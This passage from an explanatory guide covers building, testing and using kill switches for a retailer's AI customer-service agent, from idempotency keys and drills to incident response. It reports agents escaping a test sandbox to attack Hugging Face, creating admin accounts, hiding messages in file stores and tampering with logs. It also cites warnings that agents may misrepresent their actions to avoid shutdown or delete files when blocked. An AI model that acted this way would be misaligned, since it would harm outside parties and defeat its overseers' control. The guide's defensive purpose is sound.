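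The frameworks' maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the preprint, but LangGraph's maintainers had acknowledged part of the problem. One of them had filed an issue about runs with several pending approvals, and the issue was still open in July 2026. By then, the project had merged a partial fix for single approvals and closed three related bugs. Several other developers reproduced the crash fault that Khan reported, and there are three proposed fixes for it.

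*Airlock*, by a different group of researchers, compares later releases using their documentation and code. It notes that cancelling a LangGraph run stops the program doing the work, although a tool call may already have started. OpenAI's framework still does not stop tools that block execution until they finish. CrewAI's later release has a hook that runs before each tool call and can refuse it, but some errors in the hook let the call through. These findings support Khan's on cancellation. The researchers did not repeat the test of parallel actions, so a company should run that test on the version it uses.

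### Keys, delays and corrections

The retailer can reduce all of these risks without waiting for a framework to change. For refunds, the most useful measure is an idempotency key, a label that the retailer's code attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. If the payment company receives two refund requests with the same key, it pays once and returns the first result again. After a crash, the retailer's code can therefore resend the request without knowing whether the first one succeeded. Stripe, among other companies, accepts such keys.

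The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ between refunds, and several obvious choices fail:

- A new random key for each attempt makes a repeat look like a separate refund.
- The order number alone blocks a legitimate second refund, for example when another item from the same order arrives broken.
- The order number with the amount fails if the model proposes $40 the first time and $45 after a restart. The payment company would see two refunds and could pay both.

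A safer method is to create the key once, when the code first accepts the proposed refund, and store it with the order before sending anything. This code must run outside any step the framework might restart, or each restart will create a new key. The retailer should also ask how long the payment company keeps keys, since a retry after that could refund the customer again.

Idempotency keys prevent a retry from paying a refund twice, but if the earlier attempt failed, a retry after someone has used the kill switch would still pay it. The gateway therefore has to refuse retries like any other call. Staff can look up the refund at the payment company to see whether it went through.

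Some email services may not accept keys. The retailer's code then has to record each message either before or after sending it. If it records first and crashes before sending, the customer may never get the message. If it sends first and crashes before recording, the customer may get it twice. For a refund announcement, a duplicate is usually a smaller problem than a missing message.

#### Waiting before sending

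Delaying an action postpones its commit point. If the retailer holds outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes, closing the email connector during that time prevents them from being sent. The program that empties the queue has to check the connector's flag just before it sends each message, or it will keep sending after the connector is closed.

Suppose an agent writes 83 emails an hour, each held for ten minutes before it is sent, and a fault affects all of them. If staff close the connector within ten minutes of the first faulty email, none goes out. If they take half an hour, about 28 go out, compared with about 42 without the delay. A delay of *d* stops only the emails written in the last *d* before the connector closes, so it stops a larger share of the faulty emails when staff notice the fault quickly.

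Refunds can wait much longer, because customers already wait 5 to 10 business days for the money. The retailer could hold each day's refunds until the next morning, when a supervisor could delete the wrong ones before any money moved. Until then, the agent should tell customers that the retailer is processing their refund, since "we have refunded you" would be false.

#### Correcting what has already happened

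Once an action has passed its commit point, the retailer can only take a compensating action, a second action that offsets the first. Database engineers developed this idea in the 1980s for long jobs that they could not simply reverse. Each step has a matching correction, and if the job fails, the program runs the corrections for the finished steps. Khan points to Atomix, a system that applies the idea to agents by delaying the actions it can and compensating for the rest.

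For the customer who was falsely told about a refund, the compensating action is an email saying that the retailer has not approved it. The email cannot undo anything the customer has done in the meantime, such as buying a replacement. The retailer may decide that paying the $40 costs less than withdrawing the promise.

A compensating action can go wrong in the same ways as the action it corrects. A program that sends corrections may crash and send them twice, so it needs its own idempotency keys. If the alarm was false, automatic corrections would tell customers with valid refunds that they would not receive them. A person should therefore approve any correction that reaches customers, even when software prepares it.

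The agent's records need correcting too. In one of *Airlock*'s tests, a smart-home assistant had read a faulty device schedule before the alarm went off. The system blocked every later command to the lamp, but the assistant gave no correct answers because the schedule was still in its memory. The retailer's agent could likewise repeat the promise of $40 in its next conversation with the customer if the promise stays in the ticket notes without a correction.

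## Testing the switch before live use

The retailer now has a flag for each connector, tokens it can revoke, idempotency keys and a queue for outgoing email. Each may work alone but fail in combination with the others, and a switch that has worked before can fail the first time staff use it on something new. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, used a kill switch to turn off some test rules in a security tool. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used this switch in several earlier incidents and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule of this type. The switch skipped the rules correctly, but later code tried to read the rules' results and failed because there were none. Sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

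The bug had been in the code for many years, and one test of that type of rule would probably have exposed it. The retailer therefore has to test each situation where it might use the switch, and check both what stops and what keeps running.

### Writing the pass condition first

Before each of the framework tests, Khan fixed a rule for what would count as a failure, so every test had a yes-or-no result. Without such a rule, a team that has just built a switch will find reasons to accept a stop that took 35 seconds. For refunds, the retailer could require all of the following:

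- No refund lands more than 30 seconds after the supervisor presses the switch.
- No refund lands twice.
- Order lookup, ticket notes and email keep working.
- Legitimate refunds go through again once staff reopen the connector.

The retailer should base the 30 seconds on the loss it can accept. A faulty agent that pays 10 refunds a minute could pay five more in that time, for a total of $250 if each is at the $50 limit.

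Time to stop is measured from when the supervisor presses the button to when the payment company receives the last refund. If no refund arrives after the button press, it is zero. Measuring from when the gateway receives the command would miss any delay between the button press and the gateway. Both times should come from the same clock, because if the payment company's clock is ten seconds behind, a 35-second stop looks like a 25-second one.

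### Stand-ins that record every effect

For most tests, the retailer replaces the payment company with a small program that accepts the same requests, returns realistic replies and records the time, order, amount and idempotency key of each refund. The program can also simulate faults on demand, such as taking ten seconds to accept a refund, or accepting one and never replying. Many services also offer test accounts, which show whether the retailer's requests and credentials are in the right form. As in shadow mode, the test system should hold no live refund token.

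The retailer should count refunds in the stand-in's record and ignore the agent's reports. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, and recommends independent monitoring that checks agents' reports against system logs. A framework's "cancelled" message is also unreliable evidence, since tools can finish their work after it appears.

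A broken switch can pass the test if the agent happens to request no refunds after the command, because the count is then zero whether or not the switch works. The test script should request a refund every second, before and after the command, and the record should show refunds arriving before it. Khan took a similar precaution when testing a block on writing files. Khan first confirmed that the machine enforced such blocks at all, so that a machine that didn't enforce them could not produce a false pass.

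The daily cap can also hide a broken switch. At one refund a second, a cap of 20 would stop the refunds within 20 seconds, so a switch that did nothing would still appear to meet the 30-second limit. The retailer should raise the cap in the test system and test the cap separately.

Each trial has to last longer than the longest wait in the system. If the retailer's code retries a failed refund after 90 seconds, a trial that ends after a minute will be over before the retry happens. If a job normally runs the next morning, the tester can reschedule it to start a minute after the stop command.

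A fixed script should replace the model at first, so that every trial makes the same calls. Automatic retries should also be off at first. Khan limited each step to one attempt when testing Temporal, so that the engine's own retries could not cause a failure that seemed to have another cause. A later round of tests should turn retries on, because the retailer's live system will retry.

### Ten cases to run

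| Case | How to set it up | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | Close refunds while nothing is running, then ask for one | The button changes a setting that the gateway never reads |
| Call in progress | Make the stand-in slow, and close refunds while it is working | A retry goes out after the stop |
| Parallel calls | Have the script request two refunds and an email at once | The stop catches only one of the calls |
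| Queued and scheduled jobs | Fill the queue and schedule a job, then close refunds | The sending program never checks the flag |
| Sub-agents | Let a helper agent request the refund | The helper has its own credential or route |
| Restart after the stop | Restart the agent, then its whole machine | The agent comes back with refunds open |
| Peak load | Send several times the busiest hour's traffic | Extra copies of the gateway use an old flag |
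| Flag service unreachable | Cut the gateway off from the flag database | The gateway fails open |
| Operator locked out | Disable the usual login | The switch depends on a system that is down |
| Wrong agent selected | Have an employee pick the wrong name, or none | The stop hits another agent, or all of them |

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because no customer starts them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automatic task, introduced that month, to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to carry. The task sent its query with an empty value, so the service returned every address block that customers had brought to Cloudflare instead of only those awaiting removal. About 1,100 blocks went offline in 50 minutes before an engineer ended the task and disabled its schedule. Engineers had tested the steps a customer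 would follow but not the task acting by itself, and the mock data in their test environment was inadequate. The retailer's tests should likewise include refunds that run without an open customer conversation.

An empty selection caused a similar accident at Google. During a routine test of the software that retires old machines, a second request for the same site returned an empty list. The software treated the empty list as every machine at all of Google's small sites of that type and sent them to have their disks wiped, according to Google's *Emergency Response*. The retailer's switch should reject any command that names no agent and have a separate button for stopping all of them. If an empty command applied to every agent, a bug that emptied the selection in a "reopen" command would restore connectors that staff had closed for good reason.

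Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that during outages in November and December 2025, the company's security systems locked staff out of the tools they needed for the repair. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their own settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare check that was down. To test for this kind of lockout, the retailer can disable its usual login service and ask a supervisor to close refunds without it.

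### Reading the results

The results below are invented. A script ran the first eight cases 30 times each and pressed the switch at a random moment in each trial. The 240 trials took about two minutes each, or eight hours in total. For the last two cases, eight employees took one trial each, and the retailer allowed three minutes from the employee's first attempt.

| Case | Trials | Median time to stop | Longest | Result |
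|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | 30 | 0 s | 0 s | Pass |
| Call in progress | 30 | 4.9 s | 9.8 s | Pass |
| Parallel calls | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.9 s | Pass |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | 30 | 0 s | 0.7 s | Pass |
| Sub-agents | 30 | 0 s | 0.8 s | Pass |
| Restart after the stop | 30 | 0 s | 0.6 s | Pass |
| Peak load | 30 | 28 s | 58 s | **Fail: 14 trials over 30 s** |
| Flag service unreachable | 30 | 0 s | 0 s | Pass |
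| Operator locked out | 8 | 70 s | 130 s | Pass (limit 180 s) |
| Wrong agent selected | 8 | 55 s | 150 s | Pass (limit 180 s) |

The pass condition applies to the longest time. The median for peak load is under 30 seconds, so a report with only medians would not have shown the failure.

The 30 times were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 60 seconds, as they would be if a gateway cached the flag for a minute. According to the gateway's log, every late refund passed through a second copy of the gateway, which the hosting system starts only under heavy load. That copy had an old settings file that made it cache the flag for 60 seconds, while the main copy looks up the flag for every refund.

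The retailer fixes the problem by giving both copies the same settings. It then reruns all eight scripted cases, because the extra lookups could overload the flag database, and a gateway that fails closed would then refuse legitimate refunds. Suppose the second round of peak-load trials has no failures and a longest time of 1.4 seconds. Neither the 14 failures nor the 16 passes from the first round count as evidence about the repaired switch.

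### How much a clean record proves

A switch that passes 30 independent trials at peak load may still fail there sometimes. The 3/*n* rule of thumb for rollout stages also applies to these trials, and it puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 10%. The exact limit is 9.5%, since a switch with that failure rate would pass all 30 trials about 5% of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05).

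| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 300 clean runs, Khan gives an upper limit of 1.3%, using a slightly more cautious formula.

Whether 9.5% is good enough depends on how often the retailer needs the switch and how much harm a failure would do. If the retailer closes refunds in an emergency twice a year, a switch that fails 9.5% of the time would fail about once in five years, and the daily cap would still limit the loss from calls that pass through the gateway. No cap on email makes a single bad message harmless, so the email switch warrants the 300 trials, which take ten hours of computer time. The two staff cases will never have that many trials. Tests with eight employees can show that a procedure is workable, but one employee in four could still be unable to follow it.

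These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situation in which the switch will be used. Suppose the test script always started the gateway, waited 50 seconds and then pressed the switch. The faulty copy's flag would refresh ten seconds later every time, so the case would pass all 30 trials, even though it fails half the time when someone presses the switch at a random moment. Repeating the same trial 30 times gives no more evidence than running it once, so the script should vary the timing of the command, the number of conversations and the machine that handles them.

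Testers should count results separately for each case, because clean trials of an easy case, however many, are no evidence that the switch works in a hard one. A tester who had tried only the 331 later-round actions in Khan's random workflows on LangGraph could have claimed a failure rate below 1%, yet every action in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. Pooling cases also understates the failure rate in the hard case, though less severely. The retailer's 14 failures are 6% of its 240 scripted trials but 47% of the trials at peak load, when it may most need the switch.

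### What a sandbox leaves out

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using a sandbox, a test environment cut off from live systems, before an agent goes into production. It also cautions that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, but that matters less here than in tests of its judgment, because the switch should work whatever the agent does. Differences between the sandbox and the live system matter more. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of Google's disaster tests, notes that a sandbox's configuration may differ significantly from the live system's. In the retailer's case, a test at peak load would have passed in a sandbox with only one copy of the gateway.

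A stand-in also cannot show how the real payment company handles revocation. It rejects a revoked token as quickly as its programmer set it to, but the real service may keep accepting the token for some time. The company's own test accounts might run on a smaller system that behaves differently from both.

The retailer can find out with a live drill during the staff-only stage, when no customer can yet reach the refund connector:

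1. Ten employees each place a $1 order and ask the agent for a refund, spread over five minutes.
2. After three refunds have gone through, a supervisor closes the connector. The agent should pass the other requests to staff.
3. Someone compares the time of the command with the last refund in the payment company's own records.
4. An engineer revokes the refund token. From a separate machine that bypasses the gateway, a small program then uses a copy of the old access token to make a harmless read every ten seconds.
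5. The program continues for ten minutes after the first refusal, in case another of the company's servers still accepts the token. The engineer then deletes the copy.
6. Staff install a new token, reopen the connector and check that each order is refunded exactly once.

If the old token still works after 40 minutes, a thief could use it for at least that long, and the retailer can ask the payment company for shorter-lived tokens or a faster way to block them. The delay could be longer on another day, so the measurement is worth repeating. For the other connectors, the drill can use employees' mailboxes and a dummy support ticket.

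The drill includes both closing the connector and reopening it, and both matter equally. Google Cloud similarly advises software teams to try rolling back to the old version of a release while the new one is working well. If the rollback fails, engineers can return to the new version and investigate calmly.

### Practising with the people on shift

A supervisor who has never used the switch may not know where it is. Google has tested its staff as well as its systems since 2006, when it started its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT). According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the programme began with role-playing exercises. Google later began switching off live systems, a practice now known as chaos engineering or fault injection.

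*Weathering the Unexpected* describes an exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by taking down a data centre. The outage broke the authentication systems and locked most teams out of their workstations. A system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, but the only people who could give critical approvals or name replacements were at headquarters and therefore unreachable. In the first drill of the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google discovered that the line held only 40.

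Google keeps key experts and managers out of these drills. The retailer can do the same by running its drill on a Sunday evening without the engineer who built the switch. The supervisor on duty should know that drills happen but not when. A colleague gives the supervisor a written alarm, such as "the agent has refunded the same order twice", and times how long the supervisor takes to shut off refunds. If it takes six minutes because the link to the switch was in an old email, the retailer can fix that in an afternoon.

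Staff also need repeated practice. Google advises teams to practise and refine their disaster procedures until they become second nature. After its outages, Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, which had previously been open to only a handful of people. Cloudflare says it practised with small teams and then, on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 employees.

Each company is describing its own programme, and none of these accounts includes a comparison with companies that do not run drills. Google's turnout may have risen from one person to more than 100 partly because staff had heard about the first attempt. The defects are firmer evidence of the drills' value, because nobody had noticed in the written plans that the conference line had only 40 places or that the approval system had no approvers.

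### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version the retailer tested. In Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, the command that broke the older version of its traffic software caused no error in the newer one, written in another programming language. The retailer should rerun the scripted cases whenever it changes the model, the framework, the gateway or the hosting, and whenever a service changes its tokens. The scripts run overnight without staff, so the retailer has little reason to skip them when a change seems harmless.

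A new connector needs its own pass condition, stand-in and live drill. It can also break existing switches, for example if its code expects a reply from a connector that staff have closed. Four connectors can be open or closed in 2^4 = 16 combinations, and the retailer can test them all. Ten connectors have 1,024 combinations, so it is more practical to test closing each one alone, each pair, and all ten together, which makes 56 tests.

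Some faults appear without any change on the retailer's side. Passwords expire, and supervisors leave or move to other shifts. A live drill and a staff drill every three months would catch most of these faults, although no published evidence supports that interval.

### When a drill causes the outage

*Weathering the Unexpected* acknowledges that Google's drills on live systems have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. In one test, engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Within minutes, staff and outside users could not reach key systems. The engineers called off the test, but their procedure for restoring access failed because nobody had tested it. Google reports that they restored everything within an hour using another method that they had tested. Since then, Google has required engineers to test restoration procedures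 thoroughly before any test on that scale.

An emergency measure can also make a real emergency worse. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried to relieve overloaded servers with a risky procedure that instead made the failure spread.

The retailer's risk is much smaller. With the refund connector in full use, closing it for 15 minutes delays about one of the day's 100 refunds. Stopping the whole agent for as long would send about 21 conversations to staff. If the connector failed to reopen, staff could pay refunds by hand until someone repaired it. Closing refunds in a live drill therefore does little harm compared with discovering a broken switch while a faulty agent is paying everyone. A firewall rule that might also block customers' payments is riskier, so the retailer should test it in the sandbox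 first, then live at a quiet hour with the network staff present.

Google's precautions also suit a small company. People who know the different systems review each test beforehand, and each test has a written plan for reverting it. A group of experts watches while the test runs. Google exempts services that its engineers already know would fail, since the engineers would learn nothing from breaking them. If the retailer knows that its email queue ignores the flag, it should repair the queue before it tests the email switch.

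## Deciding to stop, and restoring service afterwards

The retailer has to decide in advance what will trigger the kill switch and who may use it, and it needs a plan for reopening the connector. In a drill, timing starts when a colleague hands the supervisor a written alarm, but in a real emergency the agent may have been paying wrong refunds for days before anyone raises an alarm.

### What triggers a stop

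A stop can begin with a threshold in the gateway, an alert to staff or a report from outside the company. A threshold is the fastest because nobody has to read a message first. The retailer's rollback conditions already separate the events that should close a connector at once from those that should alert a supervisor. Outside reports are usually the slowest, but customers and payment companies sometimes notice damage that the retailer never thought to measure.

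ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) documents an automatic stop for agents in the company's workplace software. A trigger starts an agent whenever a record, such as a support ticket, meets a set condition. A badly written condition can match the same record repeatedly, and the customer pays for every run.

With the default settings, a day counts as a breach if at least 25 records have each started the agent five times or more. A job checks the counts once a day and emails the people who created the trigger and the agent. After three breach days in a row, it can disable the trigger. By then the agent has run at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 times. The product only sends warnings by default, so an administrator must have turned on "enforce" mode for the job to disable the trigger.

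A trigger that ran the agent a thousand times a day on 24 records would never count as a breach. Neither would one that ran it once on every record, even if each run paid a customer a wrong refund. The settings suit ServiceNow's purpose of preventing wasted charges, since a few days of waste may do less harm than disabling a trigger that people need. They would be far too slow for agents that issue refunds or send email.

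### Missed faults and false alarms

A low threshold catches faults sooner but also closes the connector when nothing is wrong. Suppose the refund connector has passed every rollout stage and the retailer has raised the cap to 150 refunds a day. The agent pays about 100 justified refunds a day, or 4.2 an hour. A fault then makes it wrongly refund one conversation in ten, which adds 8.3 refunds an hour. At the end of each hour, the gateway counts the refunds and closes the connector if the count has reached the threshold.

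The number of justified refunds varies from hour to hour. If customers request refunds independently of one another, the hourly counts follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count from the average alone. The costs below are based on two such faults a year, $50 for each wrong refund, and $20 of a supervisor's time for each false alarm.

| Refunds in an hour that close the connector | False alarms a year | Wrong refunds per fault, on average | Cost a year |
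|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 540 | 9 | $11,700 |
| 10 | 93 | 10 | $2,900 |
| 12 | 11 | 14 | $1,600 |
| 15 | Fewer than 1 | 30 | $3,000 |

A threshold of 12 costs the least. At 8, the connector would close without cause more than once a day, and supervisors would probably start reopening it without checking first. If each wrong refund cost $500, the cheapest threshold would fall to 10. Email has no such threshold and still depends on fixed recipients and standard messages for protection.

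The hourly threshold is slow to catch less frequent errors. If the agent wrongly refunded 2% of conversations, a threshold of 12 would take about 60 hours on average to close the connector, after 100 wrong refunds. A second threshold of 130 refunds a day would usually catch this fault after one day and 40 wrong refunds, with less than one false alarm a year. Real customers also arrive in rushes, so the retailer should count refunds per 100 conversations or set separate thresholds for busy hours. To catch faults too rare to noticeably raise either count, the retailer depends on staff checking samples and customers complaining.

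### Why detection is the slow part

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of hacking ability. The models ran "under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that their agents were the likely source. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

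The first containment measures took only hours. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used to exchange messages. Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version still running. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of agents, which is meant to prevent this kind of search.

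These dates come from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation focused on what the agents did, so it is less of a check on how quickly OpenAI's staff responded.

Another case from the same summer took much longer to detect. On 18 June, or 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing old test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, 29 days after that.

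OpenAI sent that email to an address for tips from the public. Services Australia read it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). That is a large improvement on 83 days, but it is only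 one case and relies on the company's own account.

The retailer's customers would probably complain in the chat, where the agent would answer them. The agent's code should forward to staff any message that disputes a refund or an email, and the website needs a contact address that bypasses the agent. Someone on every shift has to read that inbox and be able to use the kill switch.

#### Stolen tokens at Drift

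Detection is also slow when a thief uses an agent's credentials. Many businesses had connected Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer records at Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the misuse of Drift's tokens back to 8 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens 12 days later, on 20 August. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

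The first revocation did not cover every stolen token. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had earlier indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens 19 days after their misuse and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

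A retailer that used such a product should therefore close all of the product's connectors at the first credible report of theft, including those the vendor still believes are safe. It can reopen them as evidence shows they are safe.

### Who can stop the agent, and on what evidence

Some of OpenAI's delay came after a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

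Since then, OpenAI has changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and Axios reports that its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

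OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than catching an unknown attack would be, because OpenAI knew by then what to look for. The monitor's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

The retailer should also default to stopping, but without the half-hour wait. A faulty agent that pays ten $50 refunds a minute would reach its cap of 150 refunds in 15 minutes, having paid out $7,500. Closing the connector for the same 15 minutes on a false alarm would delay about one customer's refund, as a live drill does. The supervisor should therefore close the connector first and spend the next half hour finding out whether the alarm was real.

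For the same reason, the decision to stop cannot wait for a meeting. The person the retailer has named for each shift should close a connector on suspicion alone, and should not be blamed if the alarm is false. Reopening can wait, so it should need a second person, preferably someone who did not build the connector. OpenAI is likewise writing down who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration.

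#### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Having no such rule was costly for Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its trading software, which involved no AI, made it send millions of orders while trying to fill 212. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, records more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and a loss of over $460 million, which averages about $10 million a minute.

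Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Because the account collected positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the large positions came from.

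Knight stayed connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the cause. According to the SEC, it had no procedure for halting the faulty software or guiding staff through a serious incident. It did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Knight would have avoided much of the loss if a rule had let whoever was watching the screen disconnect the software before anyone understood the fault.

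### From stopped to running again

After closing the connector, the retailer will face pressure to reopen it, but it should keep the connector closed until it has found out what the agent did and why.

#### Preserve the logs

Before restarting or rebuilding anything, staff copy the gateway log, the affected conversations, the waiting queue and the settings then in force. They also download the external services' own records, which those services may delete after a while. OpenAI's staff kept the files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They found Hugging Face credentials in those files, which led them to contact Hugging Face.

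The copies and the gateway log belong in storage that the agent cannot write to. Some agents in the July case tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. The Drift thief also deleted records of the searches, but the Salesforce logs survived, as Larsen and colleagues note.

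#### List every effect since the last good point

The last good point is the latest time for which the retailer has evidence that the agent was working correctly. It is usually earlier than the alarm. If the daily threshold closes refunds at midnight on Monday and staff last checked a full day's refunds for Saturday, the list has to start on Sunday morning, even if the fault probably began on Monday.

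The list should cover all four connectors, because a wrong refund may also have produced an email to the customer and a ticket note that other staff now rely on. Stopping the agent can also leave a job half done, with the money sent but no message confirming it.

#### Reconcile with each service

Staff then compare the gateway's log with the payment company's record for the same two days. Suppose the log contains 240 refunds and the company's record contains 243.

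| Where the refund appears | Number | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| In both | 237 | Check whether each one was justified |
| Gateway log only | 3 | Ask whether the company rejected it or never received it |
| Payment company only | 6 | Match four to refunds that staff paid by hand, and investigate two |

The two unexplained refunds may have bypassed the gateway. Until someone explains them, the retailer should assume that a thief has the token and revoke it. Checking the other 237 refunds takes about four hours at a minute each. For each wrong refund, staff either take a compensating action, such as requesting repayment, or write off the money.

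The retailer compares emails with the mail provider's record of sent messages, and ticket notes with the earlier versions in the ticket system. If a thief may have read any of this material, staff also need to search it for secrets. The Drift thief searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, which would have kept working after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens. Google therefore told customers to replace any keys they found in that data.

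#### Repair the cause

An obvious repair can make a failure worse. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, where the same orders activated an old, defective function. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so more orders triggered the old function, according to SiliconANGLE (2013).

Knight reasonably suspected the newest change, and the retailer would likewise suspect a new connector. But closing a connector only blocks calls, whereas removing code changes what the remaining software does. Knight also removed code while its orders were still reaching the market. The retailer should roll back only after closing the connector, then replay the conversations that went wrong before letting customers use the old version.

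A repair can also be too narrow. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service with some paths blocked, then resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had regained internet access through a flaw that the repair had not covered. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was. The SEC (2013) likewise found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents and had not adequately considered their root causes.

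#### Reopen one connector at a time

Staff have to clear the queue before reopening refunds. If they refunded some waiting customers by hand, the agent's stored requests for the same refunds may still go out. The idempotency keys do not prevent this, because a refund that staff enter in the dashboard does not carry the agent's key.

The retailer then reopens the connectors one at a time, starting with order lookup if it closed them all. Refunds go back through shadow mode and then to 5% of customers, with each refund requiring approval. This can go faster than the first rollout because staff now know how often the fault occurred. If it affected 2% of conversations, 149 clean ones are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it no longer occurs at that rate (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05). Collecting them takes a day and a half at a 5% share. Those conversations show little about new faults the repair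 may have introduced, so later stages should keep their usual length.

Old alarms also need attention when service is restored. In ServiceNow's product, re-enabling a trigger resets the count to the first day, so a trigger that nobody has repaired can run for about another three days. The retailer could instead halve its thresholds for the first week and accept more false alarms. OpenAI decided separately whether to restore each workload, and it did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests to restart.

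### What stopping costs

The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort because stopping an agent also stops its useful work, according to ETN, a Finnish trade publication. Check Point agrees that a hijacked agent needs an immediate automatic stop, but considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too stubbornly and, when blocked, delete files or use a tool it shouldn't. Employees may eventually work around controls that interrupt such agents too readily.

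Check Point proposes redirecting these agents instead. Software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe alternative. In experiments by the company, which sells security software, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did with no protection. The experiments took place in a research setting and did not test a commercial product.

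The retailer can apply the idea in its gateway by refusing the agent's request for a $70 refund and returning an instruction to pass the case to a supervisor, so the conversation continues. But redirection is unlikely to catch the fault in the worked example, because the agent's task is to pay refunds and the wrong ones look like correct ones. With redirection, the retailer needs the kill switch less often but still needs it.

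A switch that disables only one function avoids much of the remaining disruption. At four minutes a conversation, shutting down the whole agent would give staff about 133 hours of extra work a day, compared with 100 minutes for closing only refunds.

For larger stops, the retailer needs a way to keep serving customers. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* concerns the shutdown of whole models. In it, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight, and suggests having alternative models available. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends listing which business processes depend on which model and what data and systems are connected to them. The same connector flags have to apply to any backup model as to the usual one.

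Few companies appear ready for either kind of stop. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The 79% figure comes from a vendor and does not measure how often such shutdowns fail.

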